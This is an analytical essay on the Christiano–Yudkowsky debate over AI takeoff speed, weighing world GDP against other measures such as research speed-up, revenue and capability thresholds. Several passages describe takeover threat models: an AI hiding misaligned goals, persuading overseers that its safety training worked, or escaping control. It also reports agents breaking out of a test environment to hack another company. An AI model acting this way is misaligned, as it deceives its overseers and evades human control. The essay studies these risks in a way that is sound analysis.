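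Later that month they considered the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. A proof needs no regulatory approval, so it could show what AI can do even if regulation slowed growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that a machine would prove it before world growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought a proof before the end of the world was about 65% likely if AGI was fairly far off and 40% likely if AGI came within about five years. He didn't want to bet at high odds on whether the proof or 7% growth would come first without an expert estimate of when growth might reach that rate for reasons unrelated to AI.

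By early October 2026, neither had happened. The Next Web reported that month that OpenAI had published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. They include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can't lie, which falls well short of the Riemann hypothesis.

The two men eventually gave different odds on a question, though it had little to do with economic output. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Yudkowsky considered an AI win at the International Mathematical Olympiad somewhat more likely than Christiano did. Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached gold-medal scores. Because Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, the result is modest evidence that he judged the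 pace of AI better, but it isn't evidence about whether regulators would let people use AI.

### The odds of a slow takeoff

Several people have said how likely they think it is that output will pass the doubling test.

| Whose estimate | When | Chance of a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2018 to 2022 | about two in three |
| Kokotajlo | late 2021 | about 15% |
| A LessWrong reader's guess at Yudkowsky's view | late 2021 | 5% |
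| Metaculus users | 2022 | 69% |
| Christiano, revised | 2023 | 50–60% |

Kokotajlo first gave slow takeoff, in an intuitive sense, a 30% chance, then lowered this to about 15% for the test based on output. The guess at Yudkowsky's odds gave fast takeoff 80% and something else 15%, because he says the future is hard to predict. Yudkowsky gave no number, but he called the absence of an early four-year doubling "massively overdetermined". According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the Metaculus figure fell by about four points after the debate, so the arguments seem to have moved some forecasters a little towards Yudkowsky.

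Kokotajlo changed his estimate because of an argument by Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI and was describing how he thought Yudkowsky saw the question. Bensinger read Christiano's sentence as a claim that both doublings will happen. He argued that several things would then have to go right:

- AI powerful enough to double the economy must be possible before the world ends.
- That AI must not lead to superintelligence within four years.
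- Superintelligence must not arrive within those four years by some other route.
- People must choose to develop the economically useful AI first.
- They must use it, with some foresight, for a wide range of large gains.
- Regulation must be favourable.

Yudkowsky confirmed that this was roughly his view. If each condition had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all six would hold 26% of the time. For all six to hold 5% of the time, each would need a chance of about 61%. Even if favourable regulation were then certain, the 5% would rise only to about 8%, because the other five conditions would still have to hold.

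But long lists of conditions tend to make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky himself warned about this in 2016, calling it the "multiple-stage fallacy". People often forget that later conditions become more likely if the first few hold, and they overlook other routes to the same result. Both problems apply here. If an AI were good enough to double the economy, governments would have a strong reason to relax their rules, and companies don't need much foresight to copy a competitor that is getting rich.

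Bensinger's conditions about time are harder to assess. At the end of 2024, after OpenAI announced its o3 model, one LessWrong commenter argued that rapid progress made a fast takeoff more likely by Christiano's definition, because if superintelligence is only a few years away, weaker AI has too little time to spread and double output first. Someone else could see the same progress as the start of a slow takeoff.

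### Hundreds of billions, then trillions

Christiano's forecasts about spending are easier to check. In 2021 he estimated that research and development spending was about $100 billion a year for computer hardware and $10 billion for AI. He thought the total might rise to trillions before the end, and that revenue would probably reach trillions too. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, although he could accept hundreds of billions.

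Investment has grown much as Christiano expected. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Not all of that is for AI. The 2026 total is about 0.6% of world output and 77% more than in 2025. Another 77% rise would take the four companies to nearly $1.3 trillion in 2027.

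Christiano imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend a similar amount in 2026, $195–205 billion, but for a different purpose, since its data centres also run search, video and other companies' software.

Yudkowsky also said that spending more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be weak evidence for Christiano's view. He said his own view didn't rule out spending of $10 trillion, but Christiano's predicted it perhaps twenty times more strongly. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. That passes the $50 billion threshold if a group of data centres counts as one project. But in a later message Yudkowsky spoke of $50 billion invested in a single model, and Stargate is meant to serve many models.

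Christiano had also said he would worry that Yudkowsky was right if AI grew slowly as an industry, or if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in improving it was still small. Investment has been large, so the first hasn't happened and the second now looks unlikely. This is Christiano's clearest success so far, though Yudkowsky said at the time that a gigantic AGI project wouldn't shock him.

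### Revenue from lightly regulated products

OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. The Business Times put it at over $40 billion in August 2026, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it at nearly $70 billion by the end of September. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If the August reports are right, the two companies' combined annualized revenue was more than $100 billion by the summer of 2026, or slightly under 0.1% of world output.

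Anthropic was earning about $1 billion a year at the start of 2025. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year. In the first quarter of 2026, he said, they grew at an annualized rate of about eightyfold (Clubic reported his remarks in May). This is fairly close to the sudden $100 billion business that Christiano thought Yudkowsky's view should predict. Anthropic had been selling weaker models for years and OpenAI was selling similar ones, so the business did not appear without warning. But its revenue grew much less smoothly than Christiano expected.

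Christiano greatly underestimated how fast AI programming tools would grow. He suggested that the value of Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, that gives $160 million in 2025. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, passed $1 billion a year in November 2025, six months after its general release.

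When they discussed this forecast, Yudkowsky offered to bet on "literally anything else but that", and he would have won. He deserves only partial credit, because he also said he wouldn't be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years. He allowed for booms in lightly regulated products, and that has held up well for software. AI companions, his other example, have so far been a much smaller business. Appfigures, which tracks app sales, estimated in 2025 that companion apps would take in about $120 million that year, though many people also use general chatbots for company.

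Christiano did poorly on another market forecast, that competitors would erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips. Nvidia earned $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, more than double the year before, according to Fortune, and its gross margins in recent years have been higher than in 2021. Part of Christiano's case for smooth progress is that competitors soon catch up with anyone who finds something very profitable. They have been slower to catch up with Nvidia, even though regulation isn't the main obstacle in its industry.

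### What AI has added to growth

AI already shows up in American GDP, mostly because companies are building data centres. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of 2025. Excluding that investment, GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. He warned against concluding that the economy would have stalled without AI, because interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower. He guessed that growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference.

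Imports reduce the effect further. If an American company spends $1 million on servers made in Taiwan, investment rises by $1 million, but so do imports, which statisticians subtract from GDP. The purchase therefore adds to Taiwan's GDP but not to America's. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, said in early 2026 that AI investment had contributed basically nothing to American growth in 2025, largely for this reason.

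Even Furman's figure would add little to world growth. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so an extra percentage point of American growth adds only about a quarter of a point worldwide. Spending on data centres also mainly reflects investors' expectation that AI will be useful, whereas Yudkowsky's objection was chiefly about what happens when people try to use it.

World growth has hardly changed. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated it at 3.3% for 2025 and forecast the same for 2026. The World Bank's figure for 2025 was lower, at 2.7%, mainly because it converts each country's output at market exchange rates. The IMF adjusts for differences in prices, which gives more weight to fast-growing poorer countries. World output rose by roughly 14% over the four years to 2025 on the IMF's figures. There is no sign yet of a four-year doubling, and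 growth has not been close to 10% in any year.

In 2026, LessWrong users were still arguing about whether takeoff had started. One said it had, because AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. Another replied that the world was not yet transformed in the way Christiano had described, and that if superintelligence is close, Christiano would call this a fast takeoff.

Growth of 3% is weak evidence for either side because AI is still a small part of the economy. Suppose that AI sales start at 0.1% of world output and triple every year, that they all count as additional output, and that everything else grows by 3%. World growth over the next five years would then be 3.2%, 3.6%, 4.7%, 7.8% and 16%. Output would later pass the doubling test, but growth in the first two years would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary upswing. Christiano could still win his bet on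 a year of 10% growth, because growth would pass that level in the fifth year. If Yudkowsky is right and the world ends before then, the statistics may never show much more than they do now.

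## Whether output measures what matters about takeoff

If growth could stay near 3% until it is too late to prevent a catastrophe, world output may be the wrong thing to watch. Christiano chose it as a proxy, not for its own sake. In his 2018 essay he wrote that incredibly powerful AI would have many consequences, that faster growth was a simple one to name, and that growth was "a good barometer for other transformative effects, including large military advantages".

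Paul Christiano wanted to know what kind of world people should prepare for. He imagined advanced AI arriving when "everything is already going crazy", while others imagined a world much like 2018 in which one group was about to gain a decisive advantage. The doubling test helps answer his question only if economic output usually rises alongside the changes people need to prepare for.

### How closely output follows power

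Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, defends GDP as a measure of AI's impact in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). He points out that GDP correlates with military power, technological progress and civilisation's total capacity to produce things. Large armies need steel, fuel and factories, so the richer side usually has the advantage in a long war.

Total output can still be a poor guide to who wins a conflict. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China produced about a third of world output in 1820 and Britain about a twentieth, yet Britain won the First Opium War some twenty years later. Christiano could fairly answer that he meant growth, and that Britain's growth had sped up. The atomic bomb is a harder case for him because nobody could have predicted it from growth figures. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, roughly 0.25% of American output from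 1942 to 1945, and gave the United States a weapon that no other country had for four years.

In Davidson's own growth model, output can also grow far less than the supply of AI thinking. If equipment and technology stayed fixed while that supply became infinite, output would rise only about fourfold. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two, because more thinking can't replace materials such as the bricks in a house. The extra 900 billion AGIs could still make an enormous difference to hacking, propaganda or AI research. Davidson adds that economic signs may appear only long after someone has developed dangerous capabilities.

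### Growth can come after the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an essay about that delay in late 2020. He argued that people who worry about AI should care about the point of no return, the moment after which they can no longer prevent a catastrophe. It might come when a company deploys a dangerous AI, when the AI finishes training, or years earlier, though he thought people were more likely to lose influence gradually than on a single day.

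Growth speeds up once somebody has built AI that can raise output and people have had time to deploy it. The point of no return may depend on a different kind of AI, which may take a different amount of time to have its effect. Suppose AI that could transform the economy exists in 2028 and takes five years to spread, so growth takes off in 2033. Suppose also that AI that could permanently escape human control exists in 2030 and needs one year to do it. The point of no return then comes in 2031, two years before the boom, even though the economically useful AI was built first. Regulation makes this order more likely because it slows the spread of useful AI and may not delay the escape.

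Kokotajlo gave many reasons why the point of no return might come first. Among them:

- Automating the world's jobs requires AI that is cheaper than the people who do them, but an AI that secretly directs a political faction could cost a million dollars a day.
- New products need design, testing and factories. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and political takeovers can be quicker than wars.
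- An AI whose safety training had failed might only have to convince the people in charge that the training had worked. Plenty of important people would already be saying so.
- AI persuasion tools might damage public debate so badly that people could no longer agree on what to do about AI.
- Rival superpowers might keep their best AI research off the market.
- AI might speed up research so much that by the time one invention had raised growth, someone would have made several better ones, at least one of them dangerous.

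He also argued that if the important skills all arrive together, the takeoff is probably fast in the classic sense and nobody needs GDP to describe it. If they arrive separately, the skills that raise output may come years before or after the ones that cause a catastrophe.

Bensinger's list of conditions made slow takeoff look unlikely partly because it left out other routes to the same result. Kokotajlo's list has a similar bias. It makes an early point of no return look likely because he spent much less effort on ways for growth to come first. But to show that output is an unreliable proxy, he needs only the weaker claim that growth and the point of no return can easily be years apart, and his list supports that.

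Kokotajlo also objected to using growth to argue against short timelines. Some people had told him that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give almost the same chance to 8% world growth by 2025, because progress is usually continuous. World growth in 2025 was about 3%. That shortfall makes transformative AI by 2032 look much less likely on their reasoning, but it is weak evidence about AI on Kokotajlo's.

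### European conquest before the industrial boom

Kokotajlo's main historical example was European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and controlled much of the world's ocean trade, yet growth in world output didn't seem to pick up until around 1850. In 1000 AD nobody could have said which culture would dominate the world, but by 1700 the rest of the world could do little to prevent European dominance. Christiano had compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution sped up 10 to 100 times, so Kokotajlo concluded that even Christiano's slow takeoff should include upheavals on the scale of these conquests before growth visibly accelerates.

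One commenter, evidently Christiano, replied that European growth was already remarkable by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, 0.39% between 1500 and 1700, and 0.76% between 1700 and 1820. Even 0.14% was fast for its time. At that rate, the population would have grown about 4,000-fold over the 6,000 years before 1000 AD, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold.

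Kokotajlo answered with figures for world output. Based on those figures, an observer might first have suspected a new kind of growth between 1650 and 1700, and Kokotajlo said the point of no return had already passed by then. The commenter gave a modern equivalent in which American output doubles in 15 years and then in 7, and an observer begins to think that a faster kind of growth may be starting only at the end of the 7 years. The commenter said he wouldn't find that surprising and wondered whether he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported him less than he had thought.

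He also agreed that growth in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world growth. If a country with a fifth of world output grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%, its economy doubles in under three years, but world output grows by only 8.4% in the first year. Someone watching the leading country would get the warning much sooner than someone watching world output.

Another commenter thought the lag might be even worse than Kokotajlo said. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt describe how technologies such as steam engines, electric motors and computers can reduce output at first, because companies pay for restructuring before they benefit from it. If AI follows the same pattern, growth could dip just as AI becomes dangerous.

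About a year later, Kokotajlo reviewed his essay and stood by it. He now said that the point of no return would probably come before growth accelerates, and that most of the risk from AI lay in such scenarios. He had discussed the essay with Christiano, who still expected growth to come first because he thought AI products would have much shorter development cycles than earlier products. Companies would therefore be able to deploy one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version existed. The software company that took ten months to double its engineers' output fits this argument fairly well, but Waymo fits it badly because it needed years to spread from one city to fifteen.

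### The same AI in two worlds

Regulation can change the result of the doubling test without changing anything about AI. For example, the same models could appear on the same dates in two worlds with different regulations. In both, an AI could seize control at the start of the fifth year and convert the solar system to its own purposes.

In one world, governments ban any use of AI outside the laboratories that develop it. Output grows by 3% a year and is 13% higher after four years. In another world, anyone may use AI for anything. Output grows by 5%, 12%, 25% and 45% in successive years, so it slightly more than doubles over the four years. Takeoff is fast in the world with the ban and slow in the one without it.

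It is somewhat contrived to assume that AI would be the same with or without a ban on selling it. Sales pay for research, so a real ban would probably slow AI progress unless governments or very patient investors replaced the lost revenue.

The public gets more warning if regulation lets AI into the economy, because millions of people see AI do their jobs and it becomes harder for politicians to dismiss it as science fiction. But warnings can also come from outside the economy. In July 2026, while world economic growth was still ordinary, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Kokotajlo discussed the incident with 80,000 Hours that month. Some bans would also be a sign that people were already frightened, though a ban that came from old licensing rules would not.

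By the end of the fourth year, the permissive world is about 1.9 times as rich as the other. It can afford more safety research and better defences. But AI companies probably own much of the new wealth, and they may spend it on building stronger AI or on lobbying against restrictions.

Companies and researchers in the permissive world also learn how AI behaves when people rely on it for real work, including failures that no laboratory thought to test for. This experience helps most with visible failures. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that its goals were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. Customers could use such an AI for four years without discovering its real goals.

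It's harder to say which world could better resist a takeover. In the permissive world, many companies and governments have strong AI, which could help them detect an attack or fight back. But AI also runs their factories, power grids and perhaps their weapons, so a hostile AI could seize much more. In the world with the ban, a hostile AI starts with little more than the laboratory's computers and whatever it can gain by hacking and persuasion.

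The AI's goals and the time between successive models are the same in both worlds. Davidson thinks a particularly valuable use of a slow takeoff is research on AI that resembles dangerous AI but isn't dangerous yet. Safety researchers inside the laboratories have just as many months for this research in either world, and the technical problem is equally hard, yet the test gives opposite results.

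Kokotajlo wanted to define a slower takeoff by the conditions that people actually care about in the period before the point of no return. He named five:

- smaller failures come first, and people can learn from them
- the important AI systems differ from one another, so they don't all share one flaw
- many people are worried about the risk
- several projects are at the frontier, not just a few
- the world has already become strange and fast-changing.

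He admitted that this has no precise threshold, but thought it better to try to make the right definition precise than to settle for an easy one that measures something else.

He then described takeoffs that the test would misclassify. In one, society spends years growing worried about profitable but narrowly used AI, with plenty of warnings and many competing projects, while slow deployment keeps growth at 3%. Research then accelerates sharply, and growth jumps to 300%. This counts as fast under the test, even though people had most of what they would want from a slow takeoff.

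In the opposite case, a government and a technology company requisition the country's largest computing centres and build an AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is far too expensive to replace office workers, but it can outmanoeuvre the few people who might stop it. The point of no return passes quickly. Growth then rises gradually because computing power is scarce and the AI still has to get around restrictions, so output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, and the takeoff is slow by this test.

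### Whether the last months matter

Yudkowsky thought everyone would die in either kind of world, so he saw little reason to care about the economic difference between them. He also anticipated the reply that GDP was only a stand-in, and that what mattered was "pivotal acts", meaning actions that stop anyone from ending the world. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he answered that Christiano's essay was nevertheless written about GDP. He thought people should both drop GDP from the argument and doubt the thinking behind it, which expects effects to unfold smoothly over time.

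Christiano cared a lot about even the last six months. Whether that was justified depends on how much people could achieve in that time. If preparation raised the chance of survival from 1% to 2%, Yudkowsky could reasonably call the two worlds much the same, but a rise from 30% to 50% would matter more than almost anything else about the future. We can't work out how much preparation would help by measuring output, because that depends on how hard it is to make AI safe and how sensibly people react.

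Kokotajlo agrees with Yudkowsky that a few months are probably not enough. He told 80,000 Hours that developers would have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart training with a different design. He doubted that human researchers alone could solve the problem in a decade, but thought that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, each thinking at 100 times human speed, might do so in a few years. He thinks extra time is very valuable if there are years of it and people have AI they can trust to help.

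Christiano also doubted whether growth would give early warning. When he suggested the bet on a year of 10% growth, he added that it "might be too late to be helpful".

### Separating what AI can do from what it changes

The two-worlds example depends on a distinction in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* between capability takeoff and impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass human intelligence, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI goes from significantly affecting the world to transforming it. Regulation could make either one fast while the other is slow. If capability jumps but barriers to using AI take many decades to fall, impact takeoff is slow. Impact takeoff is sudden, even after gradual improvement in capability, if rules block nearly all economic effects until an AI forcibly takes over. Yudkowsky's objection describes this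 second case, which Davidson treats as an extreme possibility.

He thinks impact probably matters more but is harder to forecast because more things affect it, so he reports measures of both. The main alternatives to the doubling test differ in how much they depend on people being free to use AI.

| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss | Effect of a ban on using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output | Wealth, jobs, factories | Secret or unsold AI, and small projects with large effects | Large |
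| Time from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% | What AI could do if people used it | Whether anyone does use it | Small at first |
| Speed-up of AI research | How soon stronger AI will arrive | Changes outside AI companies | Small, unless the ban covers research |
| AI revenue or investment | What people pay for AI, or expect it to earn | Free use, and value that customers keep | Large for revenue, less for investment |
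| Progress in physical technology | New machines, materials and weapons | Hacking and persuasion | Moderate |

Davidson also uses output to measure impact. He takes the key quantity in Christiano's test to be the ratio of each doubling time to the next, and calls a takeoff slow if the ratio is 2 or less and fast if it is 4 or more. If output takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. His best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, then ratios slightly below 2, though he thought a ratio above 8 had more than a 20% chance. By his figures, the ratios for the doublings between 1100 and 1913 were all between 2 and 3. The ratios are more informative than a single pass or fail, but a ban on using AI would distort them just as much.

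### From 20% of tasks to 100%

According to Open Philanthropy's page for the report, Davidson's main capability measure runs from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. It weights tasks by what people earned for doing them in 2020. If people earned $50 trillion for cognitive work that year, and $10 trillion of that was for tasks AI could readily do, AI would be at 20%.

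"Readily" means that companies could get the AI working within a year if they made it a priority, and the necessary changes would pay for themselves. It also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does those tasks. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander stresses that being able to automate a job is different from automating it. Even a very intelligent AI can't do plumbing until someone connects it to a robot. Davidson's central estimate for the time from 20% to 100% was about three years.

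This measure gives the same result in both imaginary worlds, because a law against using AI doesn't make the AI worse. But if Narayanan is right that AI becomes reliable mainly through use in real organisations, banning that use would also slow the growth of AI's abilities, so the two worlds couldn't have identical AI.

The measure avoids the regulatory objection, but nobody can read it off a graph. Davidson admits that it isn't straightforward to measure, at least with present methods. Alexander wrote in 2023 that a three-year takeoff would worry him less if he were sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs. AI could therefore pass the 20% starting point without people noticing, which couldn't happen with a doubling of GDP.

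The result also depends on which tasks count. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gets a slower takeoff if he counts from 20% to 100% of AI research instead of all cognitive work, presumably because AI begins to take over research earlier. He gets a much faster takeoff if training AGI takes less computing power than he expected. With his lower figure, the chance of going from 20% to 100% in under a year is about 40%.

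### How much AI speeds up AI research

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano proposes a more direct way to track the approach of powerful AI, which is to measure how much AI speeds up AI progress. He predicts that at some point people and AI together will make AI progress twice as fast as people would alone. That speed might double again after six months, then again after three. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year of the first, so the first would be an important warning.

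Yudkowsky asked whether speeding up everything except the journal editors who approve research papers would count. Christiano said he meant the improvement in the field's overall output, with all the real bottlenecks included. If a human gatekeeper always held the field back, the speed-up would never happen and he would have been wrong.

Research inside an AI company needs almost none of the permissions that Yudkowsky based his objection on. A company doesn't need a regulator's approval to have one AI improve another's code. The research does need chips and electricity, so limits on data centres would affect it, but housing law and drug approval wouldn't.

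Astral Codex Ten reproduces a sample calculation by Davidson that shows how quickly research could accelerate without anyone outside a company using the AI. Suppose 20,000 good researchers currently double the efficiency of AI software every two years, which takes 40,000 person-years of work. If progress has become 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, the next doubling takes 4 million person-years. But a company that has just trained an AGI could run about 100 million copies of it on a tenth of the computing power used to train it. Simple division gives about two weeks for the doubling, but Davidson estimates about a month.

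The calculation assumes that each copy is as productive as a person and that the copies can divide the work efficiently. If they have to wait for long training runs or new chip factories, most will sit idle. Either way, a month is far too short for a change in research speed to show up in world output.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree on this measure, and regulation can't account for their disagreement. Christiano expected AI to take over AI research gradually before the end. Yudkowsky said that AI doing all of the research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, and so doesn't happen. OpenAI's "automated research intern", if it works as the company claims, is evidence for the gradual part of Christiano's view. It arrived while world economic growth was still ordinary, so by this measure the transition may have begun before any sign of it appears in output.

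According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo now defines takeoff as the full automation of AI research and development, and in July 2026 his median date for it was the end of 2028. This definition makes takeoff a single event, so it gives a date but no speed. Measuring speed would require timing the interval between two levels of automation, as Davidson does. Kokotajlo also follows the length of coding tasks that AI can complete by itself, as measured by the research organisation METR. This length has grown exponentially for years, but AI now does so well on METR's tasks that it is no longer clear from them whether the trend is speeding up.

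The greatest weakness of research speed as a public measure is that AI companies hold nearly all the evidence. They choose what to count and may have reasons to exaggerate progress to investors or hide it from rivals. Kokotajlo wants governments to make companies publish what happens in their research data centres, including training methods and safety techniques. Without a requirement like this, outsiders would have to trust the companies' own reports of research speed, the number that matters most for how soon stronger AI will arrive.

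### Revenue, investment and physical technology

Money is much easier to observe. In a 2023 online discussion, a proponent of slow takeoff, evidently Christiano, suggested tracking the revenue of large, general AI systems before growth becomes explosive. He expected it to reach tens of trillions of dollars a year by then. He thought a fast takeoff was compatible with anything from $10 million, about what ten people in a basement might earn, to $10 trillion.

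That range covers six factors of ten. If a believer in fast takeoff thinks the peak is equally likely to fall in each, they should give AI a one-in-three chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, whereas on the slow view it is nearly certain to. OpenAI and Anthropic together seem to have passed that figure by the summer of 2026, which would triple the odds of slow takeoff relative to fast. Someone who started at even odds would move to 75% for slow takeoff.

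His opponent in the discussion didn't accept those starting odds, arguing that everybody could already see AI would earn at least a billion dollars without transforming the world, since translation alone was supposedly a $60 billion industry. This seems right about the first few billion. The argument is weaker at $100 billion, and it would be weaker still at several trillion. But how much each person should update depends on what they expected beforehand, and few believers in fast takeoff wrote that down.

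The regulatory objection applies only partly to revenue. AI companies can earn hundreds of billions from lightly regulated customers even while most of the economy stays closed to AI. But low revenue could mean either that AI is weak or that the law forbids people to buy it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky added that competition can keep a company's income far below the value of its product, and that income may not change much as the technology improves. Companies that use their own AI internally may also record no sale.

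Investment in AI depends on expectations, so it can rise years before regulators allow anyone to use the resulting systems. In the comments on his essay, Kokotajlo agreed that the share prices of AI companies would be a significantly better measure than world GDP, though still not a great one. Investors can be wrong about how useful AI will become, and they have little reason to price in a catastrophe that would leave nobody to collect the profits.

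On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra lists Christiano's essay, Epoch AI's GATE model and Davidson's report as using output to measure takeoff. She describes output as the central measure in Davidson's report, but Davidson wrote that he mainly emphasised capability and reported GDP alongside it. Cotra's own measure, years of technological progress per calendar year, falls between research speed and output. A new battery counts as progress once it works in a laboratory, but it adds to output only after someone has built a factory and found customers. Planning rules and slow adoption therefore affect Cotra's measure less than they affect output, though some laboratories and test sites need permits too.

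Changes in physical technology can still come too late to give much warning. In Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff, AI improves its own software for months while physical technology hardly changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. In her picture of a slow takeoff, AI can't improve quickly until it has also automated the factories and machines that make its chips, so people see physical changes before AI can fully replace scientists. Her measure describes well how takeoff would feel to people outside AI companies, but it would give them much warning only in the slow case.

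Kokotajlo's proposed deal between the United States and China would deliberately make these measures diverge, by forbidding runaway automated AI research while letting AI spread widely. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". In his team's scenario, growth reaches about 85% a year by 2032–33, governments cap it at one doubling a year, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. Under the doubling test, this takeoff could count as slow or fast, depending on how gradually growth rises to 85%. Either way, output would first double within a year long before superintelligence, because the two governments would limit AI research while allowing rapid growth.
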